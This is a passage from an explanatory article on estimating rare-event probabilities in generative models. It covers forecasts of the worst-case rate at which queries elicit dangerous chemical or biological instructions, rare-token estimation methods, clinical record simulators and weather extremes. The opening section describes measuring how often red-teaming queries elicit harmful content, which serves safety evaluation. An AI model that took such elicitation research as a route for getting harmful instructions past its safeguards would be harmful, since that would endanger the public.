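which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores its logarithm follows a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. Among n queries, the worst should score about as high as the level that only 1 in n exceeds. Setting S equal to 1/n and converting back to a probability gives

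$$-\ln p_n=C\,n^{1/a}$$

where C is a constant that depends on a and b. Every tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The value of −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If each further tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces it by a third, the worst query in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have found no failures.

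Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude because some missed by far more. A simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

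A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key word, which meant sampling 100 or 500 answers per query. The forecasts were still accurate, but the method was meant to avoid counting sampled answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that the method needs a probability of harm for each test query. When only a complete answer can be judged harmful, someone has to estimate that probability first.

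### The straight line

The forecast depends on the line staying straight far beyond the data. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) lists several common distributions for which the line curves instead. If the scores follow a normal curve, the line bends downward and the forecast is too high. A line through the levels that 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 scores exceed would put the 1-in-100,000 level at 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, but the true value is 4.3. If the scores follow a Pareto distribution, which has a much heavier tail, the forecast is too low.

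Even a perfectly straight line in the test data can give a wrong estimate if the test set lacks the most dangerous kind of query. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A set of 90,000 queries would contain about nine of these, but a test set of 900 has a 91% chance of containing none. In that case, the ten highest test scores would all come from ordinary queries, and the line would describe only those. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* reports a milder case with natural prompts, in which the highest scores at the larger scale lay above the fitted line.

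Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study changes in the kinds of queries people send, and that the forecasts are sensitive to the choice of test set. Their largest forecasts covered a few hundred to a thousand times as many queries as the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which they describe as only a little more extrapolation on the graph. It might, but measuring the actual values at that scale would take a prohibitive amount of computation.

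A doctor wants to know the risk to the patient in the room, but the method would forecast the highest risk among a hospital's next 100,000 patients.

### Extrapolating from a model's internal activity

Wu and Hilton studied another kind of extrapolation in 2024. They asked how often a language model would output a particular token. Their models always chose the most probable next token, so the output depended only on the input, which a program drew at random from one of eight distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code.

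The tested tokens had probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and each method could use 65,536 runs of the model. Even the most common of these tokens is expected to appear 0.66 times in that many runs, so counting usually returns zero.

Two of the methods used importance sampling to favor inputs that lead to the token. One changed each position in the input separately. The other edited a whole input step by step, which let it find combinations of words that matter only together.

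The other two methods used the *activations*, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. The simpler one measured how far the target token's score fell below the highest score on each input, fitted a normal curve to those shortfalls, and used the curve to estimate the probability of a shortfall below zero. It did barely better than giving every token the same probability.

The more elaborate method, *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), splits each list of final activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines the first part from every input with the second part from every other input. This turns 65,536 real inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations. The estimate is the share of these sets that would make the model output the target token.

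Suppose the model outputs the token only when two independent conditions hold, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. In 65,536 runs, each condition holds about 6.6 times, but the two almost never hold together. Pairing the first part of every run with the second part of every run gives about 4.3 billion artificial cases. Both conditions hold in about 43 of them, which gives the correct probability of 1 in 100 million. The estimate is wrong if the conditions tend to occur together or never do, which can happen even when the underlying quantities are uncorrelated.

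Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, and QLD did better than counting. Wu and Hilton still thought extrapolation was worth pursuing, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Importance sampling would return zero, even though the probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

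### A new ranking in 2026

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models, inputs and tokens and got the opposite ranking. It fixed an error in the published code for QLD, which improved QLD's results, and changed how the estimates were scored.

The correction that Wu and Hilton applied to the estimates before scoring them requires the true probabilities, which a forecaster would not have. Parulekar and Liu score the raw estimates instead. For a true probability p and an estimate q, their loss is

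$$B(p,q)=\int_p^q\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when q is zero. The exponent α determines how much worse it is to be too low than too high. With ε = 0, setting α to 2 gives Wu and Hilton's ratio loss, and setting it to 0 gives half the squared error. Parulekar and Liu also multiply the loss by a power of p, so that a tenfold error costs about the same for a common token as for a rare one. With their values of ε, the penalties for a token with a probability of 1 in 10 million are approximately:

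| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 330 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 300,000 |

They also introduced a method that applies splitting to activations instead of texts. It begins with 2,000 sets of activations and scores each by how close the target token is to being the most likely output. In each round, it keeps the highest-scoring 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy in many small random steps that never let its score drop below the current threshold. Reaching an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds. The random steps follow a smooth distribution fitted to activations from ordinary inputs, which lets the method reach activations beyond those observed.

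With α = 1.5, the average losses were:

| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, positions changed separately | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Importance sampling, whole input edited | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Splitting on activations | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Importance sampling scored badly mainly because it often found no input that produced the token and returned zero. Its loss therefore depends heavily on ε, which sets the penalty for a zero estimate. QLD never had this problem, but its estimates were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting's estimates were closer to the truth on average but had larger errors on individual tokens.

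With α = 2, QLD came first for all three models, because that rule penalizes overestimates only lightly. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might prefer QLD for this reason, but someone who has to investigate every alarm might not. Splitting's advantage was also concentrated among the rarest tokens, whose reference probabilities come from only a few hits. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest hits, splitting no longer beat QLD for every model at α = 1.5. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long to run.

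Like the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, these estimates depend on the assumed shape of a tail. Parulekar and Liu varied the thickness of the tails in their fitted distribution and reran the method on 12 tokens with random hexadecimal characters as input. None of the 12 estimates was too low by a factor of 1,000 or more with the thickest tails, compared with one at the setting used in the main experiment and 11 with a normal curve. Tail thickness made much less difference on two other input distributions.

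The benchmark is also far from a real forecast. The models have at most four layers, the event is a single token, and each input is a string of independently drawn tokens, unlike anything a user would type. The choice of inputs can matter as much as the method. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a level-by-level method similar to splitting to estimate how often much larger models show rare behaviors. Changing only the model that defined the input distribution changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100.

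## Sampling error and model error

Counting, SCOPE, REACH, importance sampling and splitting all estimate p, the probability that the model's trajectories contain the event. A doctor needs r, the probability that the real patient has the event. A forecast can be wrong because the estimate misses p, because p misses r, or both. To separate the two errors, write the total error of the counting estimate as a sum:

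$$\frac{M}{K}-r=\left(\frac{M}{K}-p\right)+(p-r)$$

Now square both sides and average over all possible draws. M/K averages to p, so the cross term 2(p − r)(M/K − p) averages to zero. The squared model error and the variance of the counting estimate remain:

$$E\left[\left(\frac{M}{K}-r\right)^2\right]=(p-r)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

Only the second term depends on K. Suppose a patient's real risk is 0.1% and the model's probability is 0.05%. The two terms are equal at about 2,000 trajectories. The table gives the square root of each term, and of their sum, in percentage points:

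| K | Sampling error | Model error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 20,000 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.052 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.050 |

Going from 2,000 trajectories to a million takes 500 times the computation and removes less than a third of the total error. The resulting estimate is very precise, but it is only about half the real risk.

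The number of trajectories needed to shrink sampling error to the size of model error depends on how wrong the model is. If the real risk is 1 in 1,000 and the model is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the two errors are equal at about 120 trajectories. If the model's probability is only 10% too low, they are equal at about 90,000. With the usual 100 trajectories, sampling error is larger at this risk unless the model is off by a factor of about 12 or more.

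Better estimators reduce only the sampling term. Solo and colleagues use the same decomposition to show that REACH never has a larger mean squared error than counting, even if the model is wrong. But if the event in this example needs no precursor, a single REACH trajectory gives 0.05%, half the real risk. EveryQuery doesn't simulate futures, so all of its error is model error.

### Telling the errors apart

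The simplest way to see sampling error is to repeat the forecast with fresh trajectories. Ten runs of 2,000 trajectories for this patient would average about one hit each, but sampling error would give many runs an estimate of zero and some an estimate of 0.1% or more. Pooling the runs would give about ten hits and an estimate near 0.05%. But all ten runs come from the same model, so close agreement between them would be no evidence about r.

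A forecaster can also vary K by drawing smaller sets from an existing pool of trajectories. The average squared error forms a straight line when plotted against 1/K, and its value at 1/K = 0 is the error that would remain with unlimited trajectories. This method works better for common outcomes than for rare ones. The forecaster can observe only whether the event happened, not r itself, and so has to use the Brier score, which also includes the unavoidable uncertainty r(1 − r). In the example, that uncertainty is about 4,000 times as large as the model's contribution and would hide it.

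For rare events, the better check is to compare the numbers of predicted and actual cases in a large group. Simulating 25 trajectories for each of 20,000 patients like this one gives 500,000 trajectories with about 250 hits, so the predicted rate of 0.05% has a relative sampling error of only 6%. The model predicts 10 cases among these patients, but about 20 occur. If the model were right, 20 or more cases would occur only about 0.3% of the time. With 2,000 patients, the model would predict one case and about two would occur, but two or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time even if the model were right.

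Sorting patients into groups by the same counts that supply the forecasts can make a perfect model look wrong. Suppose half the patients have a risk of 1 in 1,000 and half 1 in 10,000, and the model gets every risk exactly right. After 100 trajectories each, the patients with one hit have a forecast of 1%, but only 0.09% of them will have the event. Those with no hits have a forecast of zero, but 0.05% of them will have it. A calibration curve, which plots the actual rate in each group against the forecast, would show the forecast for the one-hit group as 11 times too high. The forecaster can avoid this by using one set of trajectories to sort the patients and a fresh set to forecast each group's rate.

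### Where the model's probability goes wrong

A model has few examples of a rare event to learn from. Renc and colleagues had 269,741 patients for training and validation, so an event that happens to 1 in 10,000 patients would give them about 27 cases. Even a simple frequency based on 27 cases has a relative error of 19%, and the model must also learn from those cases which patients are at risk.

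Some rare events are missing from the vocabulary. Comet has tokens for only the 1,500 most common procedures, which account for 97.3% of recorded procedures, so it cannot simulate any specific procedure outside that set. It also records each laboratory result as a decile, so a result in the top 0.1% gets the same token as any other in the top 10%. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that this can compress rare but medically important extremes.

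The mix of training data also affects the estimates. ETHOS trains on windows from one long stream of patient records, so a record of 10,000 tokens gets about 100 times the weight of a record of 100. Longer records also have higher rates of the outcomes that hospitals want to forecast. When Placidi and colleagues reduced the weight of long records and grouped records of similar length, AUROC rose by only 0.6%, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a fixed threshold of 50%, rose by 9.3%. The change therefore probably affected the size of the probabilities more than their ranking.

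Small errors at each step can build up over a long trajectory. In the invented ward, a stay of at least 66 tests has a probability of 0.9⁶⁶, or 0.096%. If a model puts the chance of another test at 89% instead of 90%, its probability for the long stay is 0.89⁶⁶, or 0.046%, about half the true value. Some errors do not compound. If the model underestimates a small chance of sudden death by 10% at every step, its estimate of the total risk of death is also about 10% too low.

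CEHR-XGPT provides some evidence on long patterns. Pang and colleagues used it to generate about 3.7 million artificial patient records, then looked for people who had stayed on treatment for one of three conditions for three years:

| Condition | Share in real records | Share in generated records |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 0.45% | 0.41% |
| Diabetes | 0.18% | 0.11% |
| Depression | 0.14% | 0.18% |

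A share of 0.11% would be about 4,000 of the generated patients, far too many for sampling error to explain the gap. The error came from the model or the settings used to generate the records.

### Settings that change the odds

One of those settings is the *temperature*. The program raises each next-step probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1, which Placidi and colleagues use, as does Comet, does not change the model's probabilities. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the likelier tokens, which often makes generated text read better.

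At a temperature of 0.8, the ward's next-step probabilities become 0.944 for a test, 0.053 for discharge and 0.003 for death. The risk of dying before discharge drops from 10% to 6%, but the probability of at least 66 tests rises from 0.1% to 2.2%, because a long stay is a rare event made up of likely steps. Scaling up all rare-event estimates therefore cannot correct for temperature.

Truncation can be worse. With *top-p* sampling, the program keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and drops the rest. If the threshold is 95%, the combined probability of tests and discharge already exceeds it, so the program drops death at every step. A million trajectories would then contain no deaths, and the rule of three would put the risk below 3 in a million. That bound is correct for the truncated sampler, but the risk under the model itself is much higher.

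Dropout, which the ETHOS-ARES code leaves on during simulation, can raise small probabilities. Suppose the random changes to the network multiply a next-step probability of 1 in 10,000 by 2.7 half the time and divide it by 2.7 the other half. The average is about 1.5 in 10,000, because the increases are larger than the decreases. The real effect in ETHOS could be bigger, smaller or in the other direction. Solo and colleagues left dropout on to keep their comparison with the original system fair.

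### What discarding trajectories does

Programs also change the forecast when they throw trajectories away. For example, a model might generate 1,000 trajectories for one patient. Little happens in 900 of them, and 9 of these contain the event. In the other 100, the patient is very ill and has many tests and treatments, and 20 of these contain the event. The model's probability is 29/1,000, or 2.9%.

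Suppose the program can generate only a limited number of tokens, and half of the busy trajectories reach the limit before the horizon. If the program discards those 50, it loses 10 of the events, and the estimate is 19/950, or 2.0%. Under Comet's general rule, it would keep an unfinished trajectory if the event had already happened. If the event had already happened in 5 of those 10 trajectories, the estimate is 24/955, or 2.5%.

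The bias depends on which trajectories reach the limit before finishing. If reaching the limit were unrelated to risk, discarding every unfinished trajectory would not bias the estimate, and Comet's rule would make it too high. Sampling more trajectories does not remove any of these biases, because the estimate converges to the wrong number.

CEHR-XGPT has a different problem. Its trajectories can end early with a token that marks the end of the patient's record. Pang and colleagues discard these trajectories and generate replacements. Suppose 10 of 100 trajectories contain a readmission, 20 end early without one, and 70 reach the horizon without one. Counting all 100 gives an estimate of 10%, while replacing the 20 gives about 10/80, or 12.5%. The higher estimate is reasonable if the records end because patients move to another hospital, where they could still be readmitted, but it is too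 high if the records end because patients die.

### Simulators and real risks

Suhana Bedi, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah argue that generative models of health records are simulators rather than predictors (*Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky*, Stanford HAI, 2026, a summary of their commentary in *Nature Medicine*). "Zero-shot" means forecasting an outcome without training the model for it. If 60 of 100 simulated timelines include a readmission, 60% is the rate in the simulation, and the rate among similar real patients may differ. A doctor who treats the simulated rate as a real risk may overtreat some patients and miss others.

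Sampling error in this example is only about five percentage points, so the warning is mainly about the gap between p and r. Bedi and colleagues ask researchers to report five things:

1. how well the model does on rare events compared with common ones
2. calibration, such as whether 30% of the patients given a 30% risk have the outcome
3. how often the model fails to complete a timeline
4. whether it relies on administrative shortcuts, such as discharge codes, instead of the patient's condition
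5. how it performs on very different patient populations without retraining

Simulating and predicting are not completely separate. Training rewards a model for correct next-step probabilities, and if all of those were correct, the simulated frequencies would be correct too. A model trained to predict one outcome can also be badly calibrated. In practice, the two differ because next-token training does not score the model's estimate of 30-day risk. In one comparison by Placidi and colleagues, the version best at predicting the next token had an average AUROC of 0.834 on hospital outcomes, while a version slightly worse at next-token prediction had 0.861.

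The list does not include K or a margin of error, although Solo and colleagues note that the commentary names sampling variance as a key limitation. Without those two figures, a reader of a calibration curve cannot tell how much of a gap comes from the model rather than from sampling error.

### What the calibration curves cover

The published results on calibration are mostly good. Waxler and colleagues checked Comet's probabilities for how many office visits, emergency visits and hospital admissions a patient would have in a year. They sorted patients into equal groups by predicted probability and averaged the gap between the predicted and actual rates. For the largest model, the average gap was between 0.4 and 5.1 percentage points across 12 questions. Some of this gap may be sampling error, since they sorted patients using estimates that each came from at most 25 trajectories.

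The smallest gap, 0.4 points, was for three or more hospital admissions in a year. Because the gap is measured in percentage points, it can make forecasts of rare events look better than they are. For an event with a prevalence of 0.1%, a model that always predicted zero would have a gap of 0.1 points, smaller than Comet's gap on any of the 12 questions. The curves also omit Comet's forecasts of six first diagnoses, all with a prevalence below 1.5%.

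Renc and colleagues describe the ARES risk estimates as well calibrated and their Brier scores, 0.01 to 0.14, as excellent to good. The rarest outcome in the main ARES evaluation was death in hospital, at 1.85%. For an event with a prevalence of 0.1%, always predicting a probability of zero would give a Brier score of 0.001.

These results are a good reason to trust the models on outcomes that happen to a few percent of patients or more. They provide little evidence about the models' accuracy for a risk of 1 in 10,000, and a curve for such a risk would need far more data. At that risk, about four of the 43,047 patients in the study by Solo and colleagues would have the event. A model that doubled everyone's risk would predict about nine cases, and even if that model were right, there would be a 7% chance of seeing four or fewer. The test therefore could not reliably detect a twofold error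 in the overall average, let alone in one type of patient.

A hospital that finds such an error can correct for it. In the group of 20,000 patients, where the model predicted 10 cases and 20 occurred, the hospital could double the estimates. But a correction based on 20 cases has a relative error of 22%, and doubling an estimate of zero leaves it at zero. The hospital also needs recorded outcomes for every event whose estimates it wants to correct, so it loses part of the convenience of zero-shot forecasting.

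A model that is well calibrated at one hospital may also be poorly calibrated at another. Renc and colleagues warn that differences in medical practice could make ETHOS inaccurate elsewhere without retraining. Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on patients who were not in its training data but came from the same health systems and years.

### Weather records beyond the training data

Weather models offer a harder test, because a forecaster may need the probability of something that has never happened. *Beyond the record* (2026) explains that researchers expected machine-learned models to fail here because the models are trained on only a few decades of weather and may not have learned what happens outside the range of that data. The equations in a physics-based model, by contrast, don't change at the hottest temperature on record.

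Studies disagree about whether learned weather models predict extremes as well as physics-based ones. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) contrasts two of them. Zhang and colleagues found learned models worse at predicting record heat, cold and wind, while an earlier study by Olivetti and Messori found them slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. The paper concludes that the ranking depends on the data, the task, the measure and how the comparison is set up. For example, a test that includes only days on which a record was broken will favor a model that forecasts records too often, because the test leaves out the days with false alarms.

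More recent results favor the learned models. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compared ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model with three learned models that give a single forecast instead of an ensemble. Two of the three, GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed at record-breaking thresholds. The method first uses observed outcomes to convert each model's forecasts into probabilities, so a model is not penalized for always forecasting heat waves a few degrees too mild. It therefore measures how informative a forecast could be after correction, and a model could do well on it even if its raw forecasts never reached a record.

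*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that learned models that produce probabilities beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat extremes over land, including records. Learned models may still have trouble beyond their training data, but the paper shows that any such trouble does not currently make their forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based ones. *Beyond the record* also disputes the claim that learned models generally fail beyond historical extremes.

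So a learned model now seems able to forecast heat more extreme than any in its training data. But forecasting a record a few days ahead is a different problem from estimating a tiny probability. A few days before the record, the atmosphere may already be set up for extreme heat, and the right forecast could be 50%. A model can make that forecast correctly and still misjudge how often such heat occurs in a century.

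In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to Hurricane Fiona's starting conditions that would turn the 2022 storm, which had moved north over the Atlantic, into one like Hurricane Sandy. The weather model produced a storm with a similar track to Sandy's and a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower, and the same method worked on four other hurricanes. The search proves that the model can generate such a storm, but it doesn't give the storm's probability, because Hakim and Agrawal chose the starting conditions to produce it. Lancelin and colleagues did check their emulator's frequencies, which were already wrong for heat waves that recur every few decades.
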